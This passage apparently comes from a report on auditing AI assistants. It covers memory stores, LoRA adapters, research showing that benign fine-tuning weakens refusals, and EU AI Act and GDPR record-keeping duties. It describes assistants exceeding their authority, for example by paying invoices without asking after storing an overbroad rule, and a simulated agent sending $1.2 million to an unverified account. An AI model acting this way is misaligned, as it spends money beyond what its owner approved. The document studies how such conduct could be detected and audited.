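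The company also loses the ability to check the memory for problems. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) explains that end-to-end encryption protects data from breaches but stops a provider from offering features that depend on reading the data, such as spam or virus detection. A search for dangerous standing permissions would be another such feature. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, could make that search possible, and so could a check inside the enclave. But if only the user could open the result, she would still decide whether anyone else saw it.

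Locked memory does little to hinder research on a product in general. Researchers can open their own accounts, fill them with invented memories and examine the results, as *FORGETMENOT* did with consumer assistants. Because they are the users of those accounts, they need nobody else's consent. Locked memory mainly obstructs the investigation of something that has already happened to a real person.

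### What a willing user could show

If the owner agreed to help, she could export her assistant's memory. Google's ordinary Gemini memory suggests what that export might look like. Gemini displayed none of the attributes in the *FORGETMENOT* tests, but according to Engadget, paying users in the United States can now ask for a summary listing the major details Gemini has gathered. They can rewrite or delete any line, and Gemini keeps a dated history of the changes.

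The history would be valuable to an auditor because it could show that the owner had removed a line about invoices the evening before. The summary is weaker evidence because a model selects its contents, and a rule about paying bills might not count as a major detail compared with her job and the names of her pets.

With device-held keys, Google couldn't compare the export with its own copy. The enclave could in principle sign the exported file, as it signs the proof of its software. The signature would show that the file was a true copy of the memory at the time of export, but not what the memory had contained on the day of the payment. For that day, a Pixel owner could offer her phone's network log, which lists requests to Private AI Compute. The log could help show that the assistant had used the server that morning, though not what it had sent.

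The owner could instead let the auditor test the assistant on her phone without reading the memory. She would unlock the phone and submit a few harmless invoices, and the auditor would watch whether the assistant asked before paying. This reveals less about her private life than an export does, but it is a poor experiment because the assistant would be using its current memory and model. A trial without memory might be impossible to arrange, because turning off Gemini's ordinary memory stops it from saving new facts but doesn't delete the old ones. Also, few owners would sit through a hundred trials.

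Copying the phone's storage may not help either. El Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق* describes AISeal, a protected area on Android phones where Google has begun to store personal context such as messages and calendar entries. Hardware separates this area from the phone's main operating system. In Google's design, an assistant could read the calendar inside it and send out a summary without releasing the original entries. Google also plans to run the AI models there, but has given no date. The owner of a phone with AISeal might be unable to hand over this data even if she wanted to, unless Google or the phone's manufacturer gave her a way to export it. OpenClaw's notes, by contrast, are plain files that their owner can copy in seconds.

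A better test would use the enclave. The owner's phone could release her memory to a server that had proved it was running a published audit program. The program would submit the invoices many times, with and without the rule, and report only how often the assistant paid without asking. Help Net Security describes a similar exchange that the company OPAQUE developed for model weights, in which a key broker releases a decryption key only to a machine that proves it meets agreed conditions. This would keep the owner's messages private and prevent her from altering the results, but she could still refuse to take part or delete the rule before the test began.

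## Open models fine-tuned on private machines

A firm that has fine-tuned its own model can copy every file in minutes, but nobody can read the learned rules in those files. By contrast, Google's protected storage might prevent a phone owner from copying her assistant's memory, even if she is willing to share it with an auditor.

The small firm is in this position if it has trained an open-weight model on its old letters about invoices it did not query. Its assistant now pays bills without asking, although it has no note with that instruction.

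### How an adapter changes a model

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which produces a second model as large as the first. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The person doing the tuning picks r, the rank, which is usually small. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, so the program can add the two. (Most programs also multiply BA by a constant, which doesn't affect the sizes below.)

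A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4,096 × 16 weights in B and 16 × 4,096 in A, for a total of 131,072, which is less than 1% of the matrix's weights.

In a model with 32 layers and four such matrices per layer, an adapter for all 128 matrices contains about 16.8 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the adapter takes up about 34 MB, compared with about 4.3 GB for the matrices themselves. Everything the model learned from years of letters therefore fits in a file that the firm could easily copy, lose or delete.

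### Why nobody can read the rule in the file

An adapter file is a long list of decimals, and none of them stands for "invoice" or "pay". Each one affects how the model handles many inputs, and its effect on the reply also depends on W and the other layers. The same adapter could have a very different effect on another base model.

The numbers aren't even unique to the behaviour. Let R be any 16 × 16 matrix that has an inverse. Then

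(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

so replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A gives a different file but, apart from rounding, the same model. An auditor who compared two adapters number by number could therefore conclude that they differed when they behaved identically. A digest, like those Google publishes for its server programs, would show whether somebody had changed a file since an earlier date, but not what the file makes a model do.

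To find out whether the assistant pays unfamiliar suppliers without asking, an auditor could run the invoice test with and without the adapter. Researchers can also study the weights directly, for example to see which layers training changed most, but that wouldn't show how the assistant handles those payments.

An auditor testing stored notes could delete the invoice rule and leave everything else in place. An adapter doesn't store the rule as a separate line, so the nearest equivalent is to train a new adapter without the suspicious letters and compare it with the old one. The auditor would need the training data, the settings and the base model to do this.

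The rule is also hard to date. Gruber and Hilgert's methods could trace a note in OpenClaw to the owner's message and the minute she sent it. But the date on an adapter file shows at best when training ended, and possibly only when somebody last copied the file. The best evidence of where the rule came from is the correspondence, if the firm kept the version it used for training.

A firm can also merge the adapter into the model and delete the separate file. If the base model is public, an auditor can recover the adapter's correction, BA, by subtracting the base weights W from the merged weights W′. If the firm compressed the merged model, the subtraction gives only an approximation.

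### How harmless training data can weaken safety

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and later fine-tuning can accidentally undo some of that training. The first evidence is from 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, made models refuse less often. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in models that take sound as input, where the damage depends on how the model's sound-processing component is designed.

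Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how reliably researchers can measure fine-tuning's effect on safety. They trained low-rank adapters for two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca and the same number from Dolly, a similar collection, in versions without safety-related questions. In each run they trained on the data five times over, saving the model after each pass. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Including a further experiment on answers the models wrote themselves, they produced 150 versions.

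They gave each version 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, and used another model to judge whether the reply gave substantial help. Tuning substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled for both models and both data sets. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

In the retraining test, if an auditor trained one adapter with the suspicious letters and one without, a nine-point difference between them could come from the seed alone. The auditor would need to train several adapters of each kind.

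To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, so unfamiliar content or style seems to matter more than the mechanics of tuning. A firm's old letters would be unfamiliar in this sense, because the model didn't write them.

A reply can fulfil a request without being dangerous. The researchers also scored how toxic the replies to hate speech requests were. Tuning on Dolly made Mistral's replies more toxic on average and more variable, but changed Llama's average much less. One Llama reply that counted as fulfilment was essentially harmless.

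*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often after a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model were tuned on mathematics, sentiment and programming data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to safety. The damage was much larger when the data, though also harmless in content, taught a model to answer where it had tended to refuse. They conclude that the risk depends on the change in behaviour that training requires as well as on the subject of the text. If they are right, tuning a model on a pharmacist's sensible replies about dangerous doses might do more damage than tuning it on letters about stationery.

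Reading the training data is not enough to show that a tuned model is safe, because even harmless examples can weaken its safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that such examples pass through filters designed to catch toxic text. It also lists some proposed explanations for the weakening. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights, and a tuned model may revert towards what it learned from the much larger body of text it was first trained on. Some people also remove safeguards on purpose, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop them.

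These experiments measured whether models refuse harmful requests. They didn't test whether assistants ask before spending money, so they apply to the invoice rule only by analogy. Still, they give an auditor a reason to test more than invoices, because the bookkeeping model may have changed in ways that no letter mentions and the owner never wanted.

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing such damage, describes the developer who tuned the model as best placed to measure it. That developer has the data and both the original and tuned models, but may also be under audit.

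### Who has the adapter and its records

If the firm tunes the model on its own computer, nobody else needs to receive anything. Otherwise, up to three other parties may have part of the evidence. The table shows what each party needs to do its job. How long each keeps the material afterwards depends on its contracts, settings and habits.

| Holder | What it handles | What it may keep | What it usually lacks |
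|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that tuned the model | The base model, letters, settings and adapter | All of it, or only the finished adapter | Nothing, until it deletes something |
| A paid fine-tuning service | The letters, settings, customer account and resulting weights | The weights while the customer uses them, job records and bills | What the assistant did later, unless the service also runs the model |
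| A site that hosts adapters | The uploaded adapter, its description and the uploader's account | Earlier versions, unless the uploader removes them | The letters, unless the firm published them |
| A company that rents out computers | The customer's account, the type of machine and its running time | Bills, and the disk or its backups if the customer has not deleted them | Knowledge of what the machine was doing |

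The firm is the best source of evidence, but it is also where evidence is most easily lost. Training software commonly saves a configuration file with the base model's name and the adapter's rank, and often a log of training progress. A firm could delete the log and the letters to save space as soon as the adapter worked, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Like a memory service, a fine-tuning service can provide a second copy of the data. If the firm later claimed that its training letters always asked for approval, an auditor could check the file the firm uploaded, provided the service still had it. With a proprietary model, the customer may never receive the weights and can only send requests to the tuned version. Fraser and colleagues also tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, and found that limited transparency and control over the tuning made the results hard to compare with those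 from open models. An auditor would face the same problem unless the service cooperated.

An audit is easier if the firm has published its adapter on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, because anyone can then download and test it. The model card may be incomplete, however. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models. The researchers narrowed these to about 1,300 with a keyword filter, then used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the tuning method, the data and safety. They chose mostly well-documented models for testing, so their sample is probably better documented than the site as a whole. Even so, they say organizations that reuse such models must decide what to do with "incomplete supplier recipes".

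The computer-rental company has the weakest evidence about the rule, unless the disk still exists. If it does, the company might be able to copy it, and the copy could contain everything the firm had. If the firm has deleted the disk, its bill might show that it rented a powerful processor for three hours on a certain afternoon. This could confirm when the training happened, but a bill for editing video might look the same.

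### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it. If the bookkeeping firm became a provider by fine-tuning a model, it might have to keep some of the records an auditor wants. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain when fine-tuning a model makes a firm a provider.

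According to the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a difference, the Commission uses computing effort. The modifier probably qualifies if

C_mod > C_orig / 3,

where C_mod is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the modification and C_orig is the number used to train the original.

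If a modifier does not know the compute used to train the original model (C_orig) and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (its category for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose a company tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of text, which is several million words. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token:

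6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly 800,000 times what the company used. To reach it with the same model, the company would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens. Even the lower substitute threshold, about 3 × 10²², is roughly 8,000 times the company's total. The six-operation estimate also overstates that total, because training an adapter skips some of the calculations that full fine-tuning requires. A data-centre processor working at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the training in about three hours.

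The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of training data takes more computing on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number of operations would treat modifiers differently depending on the size of the model they started with. It also expected few modifiers to exceed the threshold at first and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking. A bookkeeping firm that had to meet a model developer's duties after an afternoon of fine-tuning would probably stop fine-tuning or do it secretly.

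However, computing effort is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. If the pairs that Fraser and colleagues used averaged 200 tokens (an illustrative figure), five passes through them would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. That is some 50,000 times less than even the lower substitute threshold, yet it was enough to weaken the model's refusals. Lawyers at DLA Piper write in the firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that they have seen institutions quickly and materially change what an open-weight model can do by tuning it on a data set that wasn't particularly large.

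The formal test leaves some room for such cases, because one third is only an indication and a smaller modification could still count as significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS reads the rule the same way and says a company that tunes a model modestly and sells the result under its own brand stays a provider of an AI system, without a model provider's extra duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

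If the firm did cross the threshold, its documentation would cover only the modification, including the sources of any new training data. That would help an auditor identify the letters, but a summary of the data wouldn't contain them. The AI Act also exempts many free and open-source releases from the more detailed technical documentation.

When a customer tunes a model through a developer's online service, the Commission also considers who controls the weights. The developer might then count as having modified its own model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission discusses tuning by another party again in a later set of answers, under which duties may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

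The figures could also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities. If the Commission raised or lowered the 10²⁵ figure, the substitute threshold for those who modify the most capable models would presumably change too. Even a threshold a thousand times lower would still be far too high to cover the bookkeeping firm.

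### Lost visibility and the benefits of open release

The original developer usually can't give an auditor access to a model fine-tuned on a private machine. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see who uses them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. It also can't recall the model, and a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

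If the bookkeeping firm had built its assistant on one of Z.AI's models, an auditor could ask Z.AI how it trained and tested the original model. But Z.AI would not have the firm's adapter, and might not know that the firm existed.

Tse and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes for direct monitoring. Developers can watch publicly hosted derivatives, share warnings about incidents, and mark their weights so that others can recognize a modified copy. Researchers have also developed ways to infer which base model a derivative came from. Someone determined can defeat these methods, and none of them would reveal what the firm had taught its model. But if an auditor found an unlabelled model on the firm's computer, the methods could help identify the base model needed for the test with and without the adapter.

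The framework also makes a substantial case for open release. Outsiders can look for faults in an open model and check its developer's claims. Researchers with little money can study it, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. An organization can also run it on the premises when sensitive data have to stay there. A bookkeeping firm has good reason to choose an open model, because its customers' accounts need never leave the office.

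The greatest benefit of an open model for an auditor is lasting access. To test a hosted model, an auditor depends on its developer, which may have withdrawn the version that made a payment. Tse and colleagues emphasize, mainly as a warning, that nobody can reverse an open release. For the same reason, an auditor may still be able to obtain the base model years later and run as many trials as the investigation requires. The firm would only have to supply the adapter, the settings and the records.

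Z.AI's framework praises openness, which is unsurprising because the company has a commercial interest in the acceptance of open weights. But it recommends stricter limits for open models than for closed ones of equal ability, because developers can't add controls after release. It also recommends that developers simulate hostile tuning before publishing a model and withhold the weights if the risks are unacceptable. It cites as an example Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before the company published the weights.

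Such tests can show how easily a model loses its safeguards, but the developer can't test every adapter users might later train. The framework is also written for models near the frontier of ability, so a small model that does a firm's accounts would normally fall outside it. For releases well below the frontier, it calls only for simpler evaluation and self-governance. The framework leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

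Tse and colleagues think the sites that distribute models are the natural place for the remaining controls, including checks on customers' identities. They acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use are often lost when someone uploads a modified copy. With identity checks, an auditor could learn who had downloaded a base model and when. If the bookkeeping firm downloaded the model once and never shared its adapter, the site would have only that download record.

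## What European law asks of memory suppliers, operators and private users

The bookkeeping firm that fine-tuned a small model is far below the one-third compute guideline, so it has none of a model provider's duties. But the AI Act also regulates AI systems, such as the finished bookkeeping assistant, and a company can have duties for a system without training a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to most of the information an assistant stores about people.

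The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026, amended the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a copy of the Act with the changes marked. The Omnibus kept the wording of the provisions on logs, reworded the provision on suppliers, and postponed the dates for all of these provisions.

### Providers, deployers and private users

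The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the small firm subscribes to a bookkeeping app, the app company is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Neither definition depends on where the assistant's memories are stored, so the Act has no separate role for whoever holds them.

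A memory service such as Mem0 supplies part of the bookkeeping app but is neither the app's provider nor its deployer. Mem0's product may also count as an AI system, since it uses a language model to extract facts, and Mem0 would then be that system's provider. This would make little difference to an auditor, because the Act's logging duties cover only systems it classes as "high-risk".

People who use an assistant privately have no duties as deployers under the Act. The definition of a deployer excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", and Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals whose use is purely personal from deployers' obligations. Someone who let an assistant pay her home electricity bill would not have to keep a record of it under the Act, though the company that sold her the assistant would still be its provider.

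Many people would use one agent for both personal and professional purposes. If the owner runs OpenClaw for her family's calendar and the firm's invoices, the word "purely" in Article 2(10) suggests that she is not exempt. The definition of a deployer lacks that word, though, so a lawyer could argue that the Act doesn't cover the family calendar even if it covers the invoices.

An owner who sets up OpenClaw herself has no app company supplying it to her. The Act also covers a firm that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use, so the firm would be both provider and deployer. Installing a free program and letting it write notes looks more like use than development, but a firm that wrote its own payment tools and instructions would be closer to developing a system.

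OpenClaw's maintainers have few duties, if any. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the AI Act, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Those rules may require OpenClaw to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but they don't require it to keep logs.

### Why an assistant that pays bills is probably not high-risk

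Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways for a system to become high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or its provider can intend it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The Annex III areas include recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

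The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying a firm's invoices. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, most AI falls into the minimal-risk category, while chatbots must tell users that they are AI. The maker of an ordinary bookkeeping assistant could therefore comply with the Act without logging any payments.

Whether a system falls into the category depends on its purpose, not on how much damage it could do. The category would probably include a modest program that ranked applicants for a part-time job, but not the simulated agent that sent $1.2 million to an unverified account.

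A bookkeeping assistant could count as high-risk if the app company also sold it for judging the creditworthiness of individual customers. Systems that pose no significant risk of harm are exempt, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. If the app company intended no high-risk use but the small firm started using the assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25(1)(c) could make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. The app company would then have to give the firm documentation and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

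General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because people use them for almost anything. The Act takes a system's "intended purpose" from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and that purpose is important for classification under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

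If the Commission keeps this position, a company that advertises a personal assistant for every task in life may have a high-risk system. The invoice assistant would probably not be high-risk, because a product that only keeps accounts would still be easy to describe narrowly. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that sixteen arbitration bodies warned the Commission that it risked imposing duties on the wrong actors.

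### Logs and the party that controls them

If the app company sells its assistant for credit assessments and the high-risk duties have begun to apply, Article 12 requires the assistant to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, places the same duty on the deployer.

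Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The same limit applies to Article 21(2), which obliges the provider to give a competent authority access to the logs after a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Only a public authority can invoke the duty to disclose logs, so an auditor working for a cheated supplier could not. The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, but that power is directed at model providers.

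The Act does not define "control". If it means operating the storage, the app company would not control a log on Zep's servers, and nobody would have to keep the log, since Zep is neither provider nor deployer of the assistant. If control includes a contractual right to obtain the log, the app company would have to keep it. The second reading seems better, because under the first a provider could avoid the duty by renting storage. But no court decision settles this for AI memory, and a company would have reason to argue for the first reading if retention were expensive.

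The condition would probably work out as follows for a high-risk version of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Records the provider or deployer probably controls | Records probably outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| App with a hosted memory service | The app's own log, and memory histories it can export | The service's internal records of extraction and ranking |
| App that runs its own memory software | The app's log and the whole memory store | A hosted model developer's copy of the prompt |
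| OpenClaw on the firm's computer | Transcripts, schedules and audit history | A hosted model developer's copy of the prompt |
| Memory that only the user's device can unlock | Whatever the server records about its operation | The readable memories, unless the user is the deployer |

A firm with control would also have to change some default settings. For example, a firm using OpenClaw would have to copy the short-lived runtime logs and audit history to a safer place if it needed them for six months. An app company on one of Zep's cheaper plans would have no API log to keep, but Article 12 would still require the assistant to record events, so the company would have to build its own logging.

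### Whether the memory store is part of the log

A provider that kept every required log might not keep a copy of the memory store. Article 12 describes logs as the automatic recording of events. Saving the rule "do not ask before paying invoices" is an event, and so is retrieving it before a payment. The store itself is the cumulative result of such events.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. It does give purposes. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it requires a log to capture events that are relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring in use. This supports recording at least some memory changes. A new standing permission to spend money can create a risk, and nobody could identify that risk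 from a log that left it out.

However, a provider could argue from another part of Article 12 that its log need not contain the text of any memory. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database, the article expressly requires logs to include the input data that led to a match, but it has no such express requirement for other logs. The Act defines input data as data provided to a system, or acquired by it, from which it produces an output, and a retrieved memory fits that definition well.

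The difference matters a great deal to an auditor. Let φ₀ be the store at the start of the log and w₁, w₂, …, wₜ the changes made since. If the log contains the full text of every change, the auditor can apply them in order and recover the store at time t:

φₜ = wₜ(… w₂(w₁(φ₀)) …).

If entries record only that the assistant updated its memory at a given time, such as 10:14 on 3 March, the auditor can count the changes but can't recover the rule. Both kinds of entry record an event. The auditor also needs φ₀, which the Act does not expressly require anyone to save.

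A six-month minimum makes this worse, because a memory can last longer than the record of its creation. Suppose the assistant saves the rule on 3 March. If the rule leads it to pay a fraudulent invoice on 12 May, a six-month log would cover both dates. If the payment happens on 12 November instead, the provider could already have deleted the 3 March entry while the rule was still in force, so the auditor would have a record of the payment but not of how the rule was created.

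Articles 19 and 26 also cover only logs that the system generates automatically, so they don't cover a rule that the owner typed into MEMORY.md herself. The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation describes only the product.

The Act probably requires a high-risk assistant to record that its memory changed, and perhaps what it retrieved before an important action. It much less clearly requires anyone to keep a copy of the whole memory store as it was on a given day, which the invoice test needs.

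### The written agreement with suppliers

The Act applies to memory services mainly through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* marks this paragraph as amended. The earlier wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* did not include the words "AI model", so model developers are now expressly covered.

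Under such an agreement, Mem0 could promise to tell the app company which extraction method it was using on any date, to keep each memory's history for six months, and to help answer an authority's questions. The Act doesn't require these specific terms, only enough help for the provider to meet its own duties. So if a log doesn't have to contain memories, the agreement doesn't have to cover them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, may publish voluntary model terms. An outside auditor has no right to see the agreement or enforce it.

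Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. Mem0 would therefore need an agreement with the maker of a high-risk assistant for its hosted platform, but not for its open-source software. An app company that ran the software itself would have to get the information it needed from the code and would remain fully responsible as provider.

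This exemption seems justified because volunteers could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads their work, and those companies can find answers to many of the questions an agreement would cover in the published code. The Act's Recital 89, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 89*, encourages these developers to adopt documentation such as model cards. Mozilla's card for memory systems would fit that description, but completing one is voluntary.

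The exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model would seem to need a written agreement with any firm that built a high-risk assistant on it, even a firm it had never heard of. The only practical place for that agreement may be the licence that comes with the download, and a standard licence is unlikely to include a commitment to provide technical access for testing.

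### When the high-risk duties begin

The Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The log and supplier duties described above don't apply to anyone before those dates.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a credit assistant launched in November 2027 could stay outside it for years. The recitals call for judging such changes by type and model. One customer's growing store of memories would hardly change the design of the type, even if it completely changed how that customer's assistant behaved. Replacing the extraction method for every customer, as Mem0 did in April 2026, would be more likely to count as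 a significant change, though a provider could still dispute that.

### A law written for stable products

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits AI agents poorly even where it applies. They say it assumes that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system at deployment, that the system's risks stay relatively stable afterwards, and that responsibility can follow clear roles. All three assumptions are doubtful for the bookkeeping assistant, because its dangerous rule appeared after release and several companies hold the evidence about it.

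The paper's point about roles is its most persuasive. A model developer can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects its model to particular tools. The app company knows the tools but depends on the developer for information about the model. Managing the risk therefore has to continue after deployment, when no single company has all the facts. According to the paper, the amended Article 25 partly addresses this, because the original provider of a system must now help whoever turns it into a high-risk one.

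They also object to the Act's performance tests. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes a standard for what counts as correct. An invoice assistant could read every amount and account number correctly and still pay a supplier it should have asked about first.

The Act anticipates some change in AI systems. Its definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", and Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after sale and requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An assistant's notes to itself are outputs that become inputs, but it is debatable whether a model with fixed weights "continues to learn" by writing them, and a rule about invoices is more overbroad than biased. The Act also contains no clear duty to record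 what a system has adapted into.

The definition of a "substantial modification" illustrates the gap. It covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. A company that sells an assistant with a memory has plainly foreseen that the assistant will store new notes, so it could treat each one, including the one about invoices, as part of the original design.

Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyze high-risk agents that run on the most capable models, where the Act imposes the most duties. An ordinary bookkeeping assistant faces far less regulation, so the Act's scope is a bigger obstacle to an audit than the flaws they find in Articles 9 and 15.

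### Who is responsible for personal data

The GDPR already applies, and its basic duties do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. The rule about invoices is personal data because it is filed under the owner's identifier and describes her wishes. If the app filed it only under the firm's name, a company might argue that the rule concerned the firm rather than a person, but the same store would probably contain the names of employees and suppliers.

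A controller decides why and how personal data is processed, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the owner's preferences, the app company will usually be the controller, with the memory service and the hosted model's developer as its processors. For data about the firm's staff and customers, the firm is more likely to be the controller, with the app company as its processor and the memory service as a sub-processor. One memory store can contain both kinds of data, so the owner may have to send a request about her preferences to the app company, while her employee sends one to the firm.

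A company's role depends on what it actually does. If a memory service used customers' memories for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use, whatever its contract said. A group that only publishes software and receives no data, such as the OpenClaw Foundation in the case of notes a user keeps locally, is neither a controller nor a processor.

### Audits, regulators and access requests

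Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor. The contract must require the processor to provide the information needed to show that it complies with the article, and to allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. Unlike the AI Act's agreement with suppliers, this contract is required for an ordinary bookkeeping app that uses a hosted memory service.

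An auditor could use this right to inspect Mem0 or Zep only if the controller appointed them. In the invoice case, the controller is probably the app company, whose own product is in question. The audit would also concern how the processor handles data, so a memory service could pass even if its customers' assistants paid invoices without asking.

A data protection regulator has more power. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can carry out audits, obtain access to all the personal data it needs for its tasks, and order controllers and processors to provide information. It can therefore approach the memory service directly, without the app company's consent. Because it enforces data protection law, a bad payment alone would not give it grounds to act. But the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so the owner could complain that the overbroad rule about invoices misrepresented what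 she had said about stationery.

Article 15 entitles the owner herself to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month and free of charge. In *FT v DW* (2023), which concerned a patient who wanted his dental records to prepare a claim, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people need not give reasons for such a request. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde*, also in 2023, it held that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A memory page that omits facts the assistant can still recall, as *FORGETMENOT* found with ChatGPT, would be a poor response to such a request. Once she has a copy, the owner can give it to any auditor she likes.

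Data can be deleted before the month allowed for a reply is over. If the assistant paid the fraudulent invoice on 12 May and the owner sent her request on 20 May, the app company could wait until 20 June to answer. A model developer that deletes prompts after 30 days would have deleted the one from 12 May by 11 June. Article 18 offers some protection. When a controller no longer needs data but the person they describe needs them for a legal claim, she can require the controller to keep them and do little else with them. An owner who suspects her assistant should therefore request this when she asks for her copy, and ask the app company to pass the request on to the model developer.

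People other than the user have the same rights over data about themselves. An employee whose illness the assistant had disclosed could ask the firm what it had stored about her. Even if only the owner's phone could unlock the memory, the firm, as controller, couldn't refuse just because its supplier was unable to read the file. The owner would have to unlock it and look. The employee would receive only her own data, and the copy must not harm the rights of others, so she might learn what the assistant had stored about her illness without seeing the instruction that led it to disclose the illness.

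### Why the same law limits what a holder can keep

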